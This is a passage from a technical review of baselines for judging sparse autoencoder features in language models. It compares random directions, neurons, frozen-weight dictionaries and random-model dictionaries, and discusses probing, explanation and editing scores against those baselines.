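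The covariance used to draw random directions should come from general text instead of the labelled examples. In a dataset with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the difference between the two groups adds variance along the concept direction. If the groups are 10 standard deviations apart, the variance along that direction is 26 times as large as along any other. Random directions drawn from that covariance would tend to align with the concept direction, and the best of a million would have a nearly perfect AUROC, so the baseline would contain the concept information it is supposed to lack.

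### Neurons and principal components

Random directions test whether the number of directions explains a match. If the claim is that an SAE reveals concepts that the model's own units do not, neurons are the better comparison. If the claim is that sparsity matters, the comparison should be with principal components, the perpendicular axes along which activations vary most, because they come from the same activations as the SAE but without a sparsity requirement. In the example above, a concept on a high-variance axis could lie exactly along a principal component, which would then have an AUROC above 0.999, compared with 0.93 for the best random direction.

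A wide dictionary has far more latents than a layer has neurons or principal components, so its best latent may match a concept better than any neuron or component does just by chance. But if one of a few thousand neurons matches a concept as well as the best of a million latents, the SAE has added nothing for that concept.

Individual entries of the activation can be good detectors of concepts. *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) tested whether the sign of a single entry could distinguish tokens belonging to a concept, such as animals or professions, from the rest of the vocabulary. Each token went into the model without surrounding text. For about 175 concepts in four language models, the best entry's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positives and on negatives, was between 0.85 and 0.88.

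When the search was repeated with 100 random sets of 50 tokens, 95 per cent of the best scores were below about 0.63 to 0.65, depending on the model. This agrees with the normal approximation, which gives 0.65 for a model with 2,560 entries. Sampling luck therefore doesn't explain the high scores, although tokens in running text are harder to classify than isolated ones.

### SAE-Audit

In SAE-Audit, Shen combined a random dictionary with held-out validation. The SAE has 65,536 latents and takes as input the activations at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have 4,096 entries. Shen compared it with 65,536 uniform random directions and with the 4,096 entries, which Shen calls neurons. Shen replaced negative values with zero in all three sets. To make the sets similarly sparse, Shen kept the 24 largest values per token for the SAE and the random dictionary, and the two largest for the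 neurons.

The labels came from Chia, a collection of 1,000 clinical trials in which experts had annotated 167 attributes of the eligibility criteria, such as pregnancy and allergy. For each attribute, Shen used half of the trials to choose the best candidate from each set and the other half to score it. A candidate's value for a trial was its highest value over up to 1,024 tokens.

| | SAE latents | Random directions | Neurons |
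|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the set | 65,536 | 65,536 | 4,096 |
| Mean held-out F1 | 0.399 | 0.221 | 0.137 |
| Attributes with F1 above 0.5 | 58 | 19 | 5 |
| Attributes with F1 above 0.7 | 28 | 4 | 0 |

The SAE's mean F1 was 0.18 higher than the random dictionary's (95 per cent interval 0.14 to 0.22), so its training clearly helped. But without the random dictionary, a reader might have credited training with all 58 attributes on which the SAE scored above 0.5, even though random directions could reach that score for 19. Subtracting 19 from 58 does not give the number of genuine matches, because an attribute on which the SAE scored 0.90 and the best random direction 0.55 would count in both totals.

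Some attributes may pass 0.5 because they are common. If an attribute appears in a third of the trials, always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.5. Reaching 0.7 this way would require a prevalence of 54 per cent, so the higher threshold is less vulnerable to this. The SAE's lead is also larger at that threshold, at 28 attributes to 4.

Having more usable candidates doesn't explain the SAE's advantage. In a related experiment on predicting trial completion, 38,115 of the random directions were present in 1 to 50 per cent of the training protocols, while only 11,082 SAE latents passed Shen's frequency limits for naming. The two criteria differ, but the random dictionary probably had more candidates with useful firing rates. When Shen restricted the search to those 11,082 latents, the SAE still had 53 attributes above 0.5.

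The comparison with neurons is much weaker. Only 96 of them were present in between 1 and 50 per cent of the protocols, probably because a few entries with very large values took both places on most tokens. For unrelated candidates, the expected best *Z* is 2.5 among 96 and 4.3 among 65,536. The neurons' low scores may therefore reflect the two-value rule more than the neurons themselves, especially given the accuracy that Nalagatla and colleagues found for single entries.

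The random dictionary could also have been a stronger baseline. Shen computed its values without subtracting the average activation, whereas each SAE latent has a learned offset. Covariance-matched directions might have done better on attributes that lie along high-variance axes. Shen drew only one random dictionary, but this matters less because luck in the draw should largely average out over 167 attributes.

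The SAE's advantage nearly disappeared when a classifier could combine many directions. Shen's classifier predicted trial completion with a balanced accuracy of 64.8 per cent from 162 SAE latents and 62.9 per cent from 162 random directions, and the interval for the difference included zero. But in the naming test, 46 per cent of the names for those latents passed, compared with 20 per cent for the random directions. Random directions can together preserve most of the information in an activation even when few of them individually match a concept.

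### A dictionary from the unembedding matrix

Nalagatla and colleagues also compared an SAE with a dictionary that required no SAE training. They built it from the language model's unembedding matrix, which has one row per token and turns the final activation into a score for each possible next token. They grouped tokens whose rows had matching signs in many positions, and recorded the positions where each group's signs matched. Each group is treated as a concept, and its value for a new activation is the share of those positions where the activation has the group's sign.

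They merged the groups into 16,000 concepts and tested them against an SAE with 16,384 latents for Gemma 3-4B, on four of the text datasets in SAEBench. Each classifier used 1 to 50 latents or concepts, chosen using the training examples.

| Latents or concepts used | SAE accuracy | Unembedding accuracy | Above-chance accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.837 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.940 | 0.921 | 97% |
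| 20 | 0.949 | 0.945 | 99% |
| 50 | 0.944 | 0.946 | 100% |

The percentages imply a chance level of about 0.2. The share retained with one concept would be 86 per cent if measured from 0.5, the chance level for balanced yes-or-no questions.

The gap for a single concept also depended on the layer and the preprocessing. It was 5.4 points at the layer in the table, 0.2 points at layer 19 and 7.3 points at layer 32. On two of the datasets, the gap shrank from 5.9 to 1.8 points when Nalagatla and colleagues subtracted the average activation over running text instead of the average over isolated tokens. An SAE sixteen times as wide had no clear advantage on those datasets.

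This dictionary is untrained only in that nobody fitted it to activations. The language model learned the unembedding matrix during its own training, which tends to give related tokens similar rows. When Nalagatla and colleagues looked for their 175 concepts in models with random weights, they found no entry that detected any concept well enough in two of the models, and entries for only 11 concepts in a third.

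The unembedding dictionary therefore tests how much an SAE's training adds to structure that the language model already has. It is not a null baseline for chance matches in a wide dictionary, because it still contains that structure. Measuring how much of the 0.837 comes from that structure would require repeating the test with 16,000 random sign patterns.

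## Dictionaries trained with part of their weights frozen at random

A set of random directions lacks an SAE's learned directions, offsets and thresholds, so a gap between the two doesn't show which part of the training mattered. Korznikov and colleagues made a narrower comparison by training SAEs in the usual way but keeping one part of the weights at or near its random starting values.

They had already found that an SAE can reconstruct activations well with the wrong directions. They trained four kinds of SAE, with the same number of latents and the same sparsity, on artificial data in which about 20 of the 3,200 known directions were active in each sample. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is one minus the average squared error divided by the variance of the activations. When all directions were equally common, three of the four kinds explained about 67 per cent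 of the variance. One of the three, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions, where a direction counts as recovered if a latent has a cosine above 0.8 with it. The fourth kind, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK then recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the others only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common.

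Nobody knows the true directions in a language model, so researchers rely on indirect scores, such as probing accuracy. The frozen baselines test whether those scores would reveal this kind of failure.

### What each baseline can still learn

In the *frozen decoder* baseline, every latent keeps its random decoder direction throughout training, while the encoder learns when to use it. In the *soft-frozen decoder* baseline, the decoder directions can move, but after each training step the procedure pulls back any direction whose cosine similarity with its starting value has dropped below 0.8. In the *frozen encoder* baseline, the encoder weights keep their random initial values, and the SAE learns only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

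| Baseline | Fixed at random | Free to learn | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Decoder directions | Encoder | A high score requires learned decoder directions |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Decoder directions, to within a cosine of 0.8 | Encoder, and decoder directions within the limit | A high score requires decoder directions far from their random start |
| Frozen encoder | Encoder weights | Thresholds and decoder | A high score requires learned firing patterns |

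If a baseline scores as high as a fully trained SAE, the claim in the last column is false for that score.

Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE with 16,384 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and confirmed that probing accuracy depends on the encoder, not the decoder. Probing accuracy with five latents went from 0.858 to 0.857 after the shuffle, while a score for causal editing, which uses the decoder, fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

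The frozen encoder is the most relevant of the three baselines for testing the claim that a latent tracks a concept, because each of its latents responds to a random direction in the activations. These latents are much like the random directions in SAE-Audit, but with a learned threshold. The latents of a frozen decoder are not random detectors, because they respond to whatever the encoder has learned.

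### Single-latent probing

Korznikov and colleagues used activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Meta's Llama-3-8B. Their dictionaries had 32 latents for every entry of the activation, or 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens of web text, and trained the baselines on the same data in the same order, with the same settings.

The main tables cover two SAE designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, with 160 latents active per token and three random seeds. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. Korznikov and colleagues tried both uniform and covariance-matched starting directions for each baseline. In their main experiments they used the better of the two, which was covariance-matched for the frozen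 decoder and uniform for the other two baselines.

The table gives the accuracy of probes that use a single latent on SAEBench tasks, such as identifying a person's profession, the language of a text or the topic of a news story. It shows the mean and standard deviation over the three seeds.

| Layer and design | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
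| Gemma 12, BatchTopK | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.638 ± 0.013 |
| Gemma 12, JumpReLU | 0.704 ± 0.031 | 0.694 ± 0.015 | 0.672 ± 0.036 | 0.635 ± 0.010 |
| Gemma 19, BatchTopK | 0.806 ± 0.032 | 0.730 ± 0.020 | 0.758 ± 0.037 | 0.722 ± 0.026 |
| Gemma 19, JumpReLU | 0.813 ± 0.028 | 0.727 ± 0.019 | 0.736 ± 0.042 | 0.701 ± 0.016 |
| Llama 16, BatchTopK | 0.766 ± 0.039 | 0.689 ± 0.014 | 0.752 ± 0.046 | 0.713 ± 0.010 |
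| Llama 16, JumpReLU | 0.798 ± 0.034 | 0.500 ± 0.000 | 0.768 ± 0.040 | 0.682 ± 0.014 |

The frozen decoder's score of 0.500 in the last row, which is exactly chance, comes from a failed training run. The dictionary explained none of the variance. With uniform starting directions, the same baseline scored 0.685.

The abstract says the baselines match fully trained SAEs and quotes 0.69 against 0.72 for probing. These figures come from layer 12, where the gaps are smallest. At layer 19, the gaps range from 0.048 to 0.112 with the starting directions in the table.

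Raw accuracies also make the gaps look smaller than they are, because a classifier that guesses would score 0.5. The share of above-chance accuracy that a baseline keeps is

$$\frac{\text{baseline accuracy} - 0.5}{\text{trained accuracy} - 0.5}$$

For BatchTopK at layer 12, the frozen encoder keeps 0.138/0.221, or 62 per cent.

| BatchTopK | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
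|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12 | 87% | 72% | 62% |
| Gemma 19 | 75% | 84% | 73% |
| Llama 16 | 71% | 95% | 80% |

Random encoder weights can therefore account for three fifths to four fifths of what a single trained BatchTopK latent achieves above chance, but training clearly adds something.

There are 30 comparisons between a baseline and a trained SAE, counting both kinds of starting directions for the frozen decoder and the frozen encoder. The trained SAE had the higher mean in all 30, and the difference was significant at the 5 per cent level in 21. If there were no real differences, chance alone would produce about one or two significant results. One of the 21 comes from the failed run, so it is not evidence about a working baseline.

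With three seeds, the other nine comparisons are too uncertain to show that the baselines are as good as the trained SAEs. For the frozen decoder with BatchTopK at layer 12, the gap is 0.029, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.02 to 0.08. The baseline could be as good as the trained SAE, or it could lack more than a third of the trained SAE's above-chance accuracy.

The comparisons at other sparsity levels are even weaker because they used a single seed. With 225 active latents, for example, the frozen decoder and the trained SAE both scored 0.70. Chanin estimates that two single-seed scores on this test must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, even without counting variation between training runs. The two methods could therefore differ by that much despite their tied scores.

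### Five latents, interpretability and editing

Korznikov and colleagues also let the classifier use five latents, to test whether a small group represents a concept better than any single latent does. For BatchTopK, the trained SAE was ahead of every baseline at all three layers:

| BatchTopK, five latents | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
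| Gemma 12 | 0.849 ± 0.025 | 0.797 ± 0.014 | 0.723 ± 0.031 | 0.731 ± 0.013 |
| Gemma 19 | 0.900 ± 0.016 | 0.818 ± 0.020 | 0.823 ± 0.031 | 0.812 ± 0.025 |
| Llama 16 | 0.874 ± 0.022 | 0.771 ± 0.016 | 0.848 ± 0.030 | 0.798 ± 0.012 |

The paper reports that the best baseline fell short by 3.0 to 7.9 per cent, depending on the layer and design. Measured from chance, the gaps are 7 to 18 per cent. These figures use the best of five baseline versions in each case, so on average they slightly understate the gap.

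To measure interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues picked 200 latents at random from each BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionary and tested, as in SAE-Audit, how accurately a language model could use a description of each latent to predict which passages would activate it. With BatchTopK, the mean accuracy was 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30 per cent of its latents above 0.7. A wide dictionary has no advantage on this test because it uses random latents instead of searching for the best ones. Width therefore can't explain the soft-frozen decoder's high score, and its learned encoder is the obvious candidate.

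The editing test, RAVEL, checks whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject without affecting others. For example, an edit that moves Paris to Japan should not change the language Parisians speak. At layer 12, with BatchTopK, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.728, the trained SAE 0.720, the frozen encoder 0.641 and the frozen decoder 0.554. At layer 19 and in Llama, all the scores fell between 0.48 and 0.54. The failed Llama dictionary, which reconstructed nothing, scored 0.485, so the frozen decoders and frozen encoders that scored about 0.49 in Llama barely beat it. They came close to the trained score of about 0.53 mainly because the test distinguishes little between dictionaries there.

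No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. Among the baselines at layer 12, the frozen decoder came closest to the trained SAE in single-latent probing with BatchTopK but did worst in editing. The soft-frozen decoder did best in editing but kept only 72 per cent of the above-chance probing accuracy. Comparing each score with its strongest baseline is a reasonable way to test whether that score is reliable evidence of learned features, but it doesn't show that one partly random dictionary can replace a trained one.

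### Whether width explains the probing scores

Korznikov and colleagues infer that "sparse probing scores can be inflated by dictionary scale alone", because some of tens of thousands of latents are bound to correlate with a concept by chance. SAEBench scores the latent on held-out data, so such matches would be coverage luck, meaning that a large dictionary happens to contain a latent that tracks the concept on new data too.

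The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of width, because all the dictionaries for a given model were equally wide, whether trained or frozen. A researcher could test it directly by training frozen-encoder dictionaries of several widths, with everything else held constant, and checking whether the best latent's accuracy rises with width.

A rough calculation suggests how large the effect should be. For two equally common groups whose averages are Δ standard deviations apart along a latent's direction, the best cutoff gives an accuracy of Φ(Δ/2). Suppose the groups are 8 standard deviations apart along the concept's own direction and the activations vary equally in every direction. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the best random direction would then have the following accuracy:

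| Random directions searched | Accuracy of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 |
| 2,304 | 0.61 |
| 73,728 | 0.64 |

The last figure is close to the frozen encoder's 0.638, so coverage luck could account for a score that high. But most of the score would remain if the dictionary were no wider than the activation. Searching thousands of directions raises the score a lot, but searching 32 times as many adds only about 0.03. If seeds vary as much as they did for the frozen encoder, four or five seeds at each width would probably be enough to detect that difference.

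Two results from Chanin are consistent with a weak effect of width. He built an SAE with 16,384 latents and a random encoder and decoder, and set its threshold so that as many latents fired as in a trained SAE of the same width. With five latents, the random SAE scored 0.744 and the trained one 0.858, so the random SAE kept 68 per cent of the above-chance accuracy. The frozen encoder with BatchTopK, at the same layer of the same model, kept 66 per cent with 73,728 latents. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different sets of tasks and different sparsity levels, but it shows no sign of an advantage for the wider random dictionary.

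Chanin also tested two trained SAEs from Gemma Scope at that layer. With a single latent, the SAE with 16,000 latents scored 0.756 and the one with 65,000 scored 0.722. On a larger suite of 113 tasks, both scored 0.763. This comparison is less informative about chance matches, because a wider trained SAE may split a concept over several latents, which would lower the best single latent's score.

The learned encoder explains the frozen-decoder results at least as well as width does. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which uses SAEs with random decoders as a control for image models, describes them as having learned encoder rows and random directions. Korznikov and colleagues similarly suggest that the encoder learns which of the random directions to combine for each activation, though they don't claim to have confirmed this mechanism.

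These doubts concern only the cause of the baselines' scores. Whatever the cause, SAEs with random decoder directions reach an average single-latent accuracy of 0.69 at layer 12, so an accuracy of 0.72 is weak evidence for learned directions.

### What the spherical-cap bound rules out

Korznikov and colleagues also argue mathematically that the soft-frozen decoder cannot have found the model's true feature directions. On the unit sphere, the directions within a cosine of 0.8 of a latent's start form a cap, and training cannot move the latent out of it. If the starts are uniform, the earlier bound on chance cosines, $e^{-Dt^2/2}$, applies to each cap. With *m* latents, the probability that a given feature direction lies in any of the caps is at most *m* times as large:

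$$P \le m\,e^{-Dt^2/2} = 73{,}728 \times e^{-2304 \times 0.8^2/2} \approx 5 \times 10^{-316}$$

This rules out exact alignment for practical purposes, but a latent can still move a long way towards a feature. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. At the edge of its cap, a latent's direction is

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where *r* is its random start and *u* is a learned direction of length 1, perpendicular to *r*. If *r* has a cosine *c* with the feature and *u* points as far towards the feature as possible, then

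$$\cos(d, f) = 0.8\,c + 0.6\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

Even a latent that starts perpendicular to the feature can reach a cosine of 0.60. The closest of 73,728 random starts would typically have a cosine of 0.09 and could reach 0.67. Korznikov and colleagues describe the adjustments as "vanishingly small", which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The limit would still prevent the recovery they looked for in the artificial data, because the probability that any latent could reach a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature is below 10<sup>−34</sup>.

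A latent can probe well without that much alignment. If the groups with and without the concept are 10 standard deviations apart, a direction with a cosine of 0.67 would still separate them by 6.7 standard deviations, which is almost perfect. More importantly, the bound applies only to the decoder, and the encoder can learn any direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes the opposite mismatch, in which a latent has the right decoder direction but almost never fires because other latents have larger values.

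Korznikov and colleagues also varied the limit for BatchTopK at layer 12. In the next table, the last row is the frozen decoder with uniform starting directions. The second column gives the highest cosine that a decoder direction could typically reach with a given feature.

| Lowest cosine allowed with the start | Highest reachable cosine with a feature | Explained variance | Single-latent probing | Editing |
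|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Tightening the limit from 0.80 to 1.00 nearly halves the explained variance and lowers the editing score, but it has no consistent effect on probing. This is strong evidence that single-latent probing can't be used to verify decoder directions. It doesn't show that random detectors would do as well, because the encoder was trained without constraints in every row.

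### Whether trained decoders stay near their start

The soft-frozen baseline came from observing one JumpReLU SAE during training. Its explained variance reached 0.80 after 5 per cent of the training steps, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its decoder directions had barely moved. After 10 per cent of the steps, the cosine similarities between the decoder directions and their initial values were still concentrated near 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues therefore hypothesized that SAEs undergo "lazy training", in which small adjustments to random weights produce most of the improvement.

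The closest thing to a published reply is *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), which compares freely trained dictionaries with soft-frozen ones. The free decoders had a median cosine of 0.231 with their starting directions, compared with 0.800 for the soft-frozen decoders. In that study, at least, the free decoders moved away from their random start, and their lead over the soft-frozen ones in explained variance grew steadily over training.

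The study evaluates dictionaries by ablation, removing latents and measuring the effect on the model. The trained dictionary scored 2.1 times as high as an untrained one but only 1.19 times as high as a soft-frozen one (p = 0.02). In the comparisons that matched the training settings most closely, the result depended on whether the soft-frozen baseline's limit was 0.8 or 0.9. A claim that an SAE "beats the frozen baseline" is therefore incomplete without the baseline's limit.

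### The recommended protocol

Korznikov and colleagues recommend four steps for anyone who uses standard scores to argue that a new kind of SAE learns meaningful features:

1. Train all three baselines with the same data and settings as the new SAE, using covariance-matched starting directions for the frozen decoder and uniform ones for the other two.
2. Evaluate the SAE and the baselines on every score that supports the argument.
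3. Use several seeds where possible, to check that the gaps are stable.
4. Interpret the gap for each score separately instead of giving a single pass or fail.

Each SAE in the study took about 12 hours to train on one A100 processor, so three baselines with three seeds each would take about 108 hours.

Korznikov and colleagues first concluded that present SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In their revised abstract, for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, they conclude instead that current scores are not enough to certify meaningful features. The experiments support the revised conclusion much better, since a weak test can give similar scores to a good dictionary and a bad one.

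The failed Llama run shows why it is worth checking a baseline's reconstruction before claiming to beat it. Training settings that suit an ordinary SAE may not suit a partly frozen one. Sparsity needs checking too. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, the random-decoder SAEs had more active latents than the trained ones and still reconstructed less well, so differences between them could come from sparsity or reconstruction as well as from the decoder directions.

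The protocol compares averages over many tasks, not matches with individual concepts. The average gap between the trained SAE and the frozen encoder at layer 12 was 0.083 with BatchTopK, but the gap for any one concept could be much larger, zero or negative. Testing a match with a particular concept therefore requires repeating the best-match search for that concept in each frozen dictionary, with the same labels and split, and comparing the best match's held-out score with that of the trained latent.

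## Dictionaries trained on randomly initialized models

Korznikov and colleagues froze part of the SAE. The random-model baseline instead trains the whole SAE, but on a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. If a latent in the resulting dictionary matches the concept of bridges on new passages, the match must come from the text, from the architecture that carries the text from layer to layer, or from chance, which is likelier to produce a match when the dictionary has many latents.

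Even a random network's activations contain information about the text, because a token's embedding, the list of numbers it starts as, is the same every time the token appears, and each layer adds its output to that list. The activations for "bridge" therefore share a component wherever the word occurs.

### Ways to randomize a model

A model's learning is spread over its layers and its embeddings, so there are several ways to remove it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared five versions of the Pythia models, a family of open language models:

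| Version | Weights in the layers | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Random, at the trained scale | Trained |
| Re-randomized throughout | Random, at the trained scale | Random, at the trained scale |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | Trained | New random numbers for every occurrence of a token |

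Heap and colleagues made the re-randomized versions by drawing the weights in each matrix from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. This preserves the scale of the trained weights, which can change a lot during training. Step 0 is a published copy of the model saved before its first training step, so its weights still have their initial scale.

Keeping the trained embeddings preserves what the model learned about individual tokens. Related words such as "bridge" and "viaduct" tend to have similar embeddings after training, so one latent could respond to both even if the layers are random. With random embeddings, "bridge" is no more similar to "viaduct" than to "sandwich".

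The noise control keeps the model's trained weights but removes the structure of the input, so the input for a word at the start of a passage is unrelated to the input for the same word at the end. The noise control and a random model therefore differ in both their weights and their input.

### Explanation scores

Heap and colleagues used five Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens of web text, with 32 latents active per token and 64 times as many latents as activation dimensions. For the largest model, this gives a dictionary of 262,144 latents.

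Heap and colleagues picked 100 latents at random from each dictionary. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a description of each latent based on passages that activated it. It then received other passages with some tokens marked, and had to use the description to identify those whose marked tokens activated the latent. The researchers measured its success by AUROC.

Trained and random models had similar scores across model sizes and layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. Explained variance was also broadly similar for trained and random models. On these reconstruction measures, the re-randomized models were closer to the trained model than the step-0 model was, and Heap and colleagues suspect this is due to weight scale. A gap between a trained model and its step-0 version may therefore partly reflect weight scale, so a re-randomized model is the fairer comparison.

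The results held for dictionaries with 16 to 128 latents per entry in Pythia-160M, and for SAEs trained on ten times as much text in two of the models. In Pythia-1B, a very small dictionary, with two latents per entry and four active per token, explained clearly less variance than the standard one but had similar explanation scores. An average explanation score can therefore miss a large difference between dictionaries as well as between models.

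This baseline does not work for some scores. A common test of an SAE replaces a language model's activations with their reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts text. Heap and colleagues note that this test is meaningless for a random model, which predicts text very badly even with its original activations. The same applies to tests that steer a model and judge what it writes.

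### Latents for single tokens

Latents from trained and random models can have similar scores but respond to very different things. Heap and colleagues published examples from Pythia-6.9B. In the fully re-randomized version, a latent at layer 20 fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". In the step-0 version, a latent at layer 12 fired on "trainers", whether the word referred to tennis coaches, medical training devices or running shoes. In the trained model, a latent at layer 8 fired mainly on "Development", but its three strongest examples were all about economic development.

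To measure the difference across many latents, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent spreads its activation over the vocabulary. Take the passages that activate a latent most strongly, and let *p<sub>t</sub>* be the share of its total activation that falls on token *t*. The token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "Stark" has an entropy of zero, while one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

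In the trained models, entropy rose from the early to the later layers. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way, so their latents still activated mainly on one or a few tokens. The noise control had high entropy in all layers because its latents could not activate consistently on any token.

A latent with high entropy is therefore not necessarily abstract, and one with low entropy may still respond to context, as the "Development" latent suggests. Entropy is more informative alongside the explanation score. In the random versions of Pythia-6.9B, explanation scores fell as entropy rose, so descriptions worked well mainly for latents that fired on few different tokens. In the trained model, this relationship was weaker, and descriptions still predicted the activations of some latents that fired on many different tokens.

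This helps explain the similar averages. A latent for one token is easy to describe, and a random model yields many of them. The latents that reflect learning in a trained model are harder to describe, so they can lower its average.

### How a random network preserves sparse structure

Heap and colleagues used a toy model to explain why an SAE finds anything to learn in a random network. Suppose the input is a sum of a few directions *f<sub>j</sub>* with strengths *z<sub>j</sub>*, most of them zero, plus a little noise ε:

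$$x = \sum_j z_j f_j + \varepsilon$$

Multiplying the input by a matrix of weights *W* gives

$$Wx = \sum_j z_j\,(W f_j) + W\varepsilon$$

The strengths *z<sub>j</sub>* stay the same, and only the directions change. If five features were active in the input, the same five are active in the output. An SAE trained on the output can recover them by learning the new directions *Wf<sub>j</sub>*.

A large random matrix rarely pushes enough of the directions together to make recovery difficult. For a square random matrix with 4,096 rows, two perpendicular directions typically end up with a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so directions that were easy to tell apart remain so.

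Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues tested a small random network that included one. They generated data from 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and trained SAEs on the data before and after it passed through the network. As a control, they used normally distributed data with no sparse features.

Before the data passed through the random network, SAEs could reconstruct the sparse data with far fewer active latents than the control data. Afterward, the difference was much smaller, because the control data had also become easier to reconstruct sparsely. A random network's outputs therefore seem fairly sparse whatever the input, and an SAE may pick up structure that the architecture introduced.

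Heap and colleagues leave open whether structure preserved from the input or structure introduced by the random weights matters more in random language models. Their examples suggest that the easily described latents come from preserved structure. A latent for "Stark" reflects the identity of a token, whereas there is no reason to expect sparsity introduced by random weights to correspond to words.

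### Searches for named concepts

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a dictionary on a one-layer language model with random weights. Many of the latents were for single tokens. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as computer code, and the team could not find sensible interpretations for them. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone provides.

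Bricken and colleagues and Heap and colleagues reached different conclusions about rather similar dictionaries. Both groups found latents for single tokens in random models. Bricken and colleagues examined the remaining latents, whereas Heap and colleagues used the average explanation score, in which a latent for "Stark" counts as much as one for a complex idea.

Two other studies searched for named concepts and found large differences between trained and random models. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied two small language models, one trained on lists of chess moves and the other on lists of Othello moves. The lists do not show the board, but the rules determine where every piece is after each move, so Karvonen and colleagues could automatically label the activations with properties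 such as "there is a knight on f3". They trained dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 latents on the sixth of eight layers.

They used two scores. *Coverage* comes from a best-match search. For each property, it takes the highest F1 that any latent reaches at any of ten cutoffs, and then averages over the properties:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\;\max_{i,\,t}\;F_1(i, t; g)$$

Here *G* is the set of properties, *i* is a latent and *t* is a cutoff. *Board reconstruction* is stricter. It uses 1,000 games to find latents that indicate a property with at least 0.95 precision, then predicts the boards in 1,000 other games from those latents alone and calculates their F1 score.

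In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied ESM-2-8M, a small protein language model whose tokens are amino acids. They trained dictionaries of 10,240 latents on each of its six layers and searched them for latents that matched 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. The concepts included binding sites, zinc fingers and other functional regions. They chose the latents and their cutoffs on 25,000 proteins and scored them on another 25,000. They counted a latent as matching a concept if its F1 was above 0.5 in both sets.

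The random model was made by shuffling the values within each of the trained model's weight matrices. This variant of complete re-randomization preserves each matrix's exact values but destroys their arrangement.

| Score | Random weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Chess, board reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Othello, board reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 |
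| Proteins, latents in a layer that match a concept | 0 | up to 2,548 |

The coverage scores need a second baseline, always answering "yes", because some properties are common. In Othello, each of the 64 squares has two properties, one for each colour. The number of discs grows from 4 to 64 over a full game, so an average property is true about 27 per cent of the time, and always answering "yes" would give an average F1 of about 0.4. That is well above the random model's 0.27, so the trained model's 0.52 is less impressive than a comparison with the random model alone suggests. In chess, at most 32 of the 768 properties can be true at once, so always answering "yes" would average at most 0.08, and the trained model's 0.48 is far above both baselines.

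Board reconstruction avoids most of this problem by requiring high precision, and it also uses separate games for testing. Its gaps of 0.84 for chess and 0.87 for Othello are the stronger evidence that the models' training produced the matches.

The protein result is just as clear. Simon and Zou tried 20 SAEs per layer for the trained model and only six settings per layer for the random one. This gave the trained model a slight advantage in selection, but it could not plausibly explain why the trained model had thousands of matches and the random one had none. The random model's dictionaries still had hundreds of latents closely tied to individual amino acids.

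### Why the result depends on the concept

A dictionary trained on a randomly initialized model can match a concept well if individual tokens are enough to identify the concept. Suppose 10 per cent of passages are about bridges, and the token "bridge" appears in 80 per cent of those passages and 1 per cent of the others. A latent that fires on this token will have a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.85.

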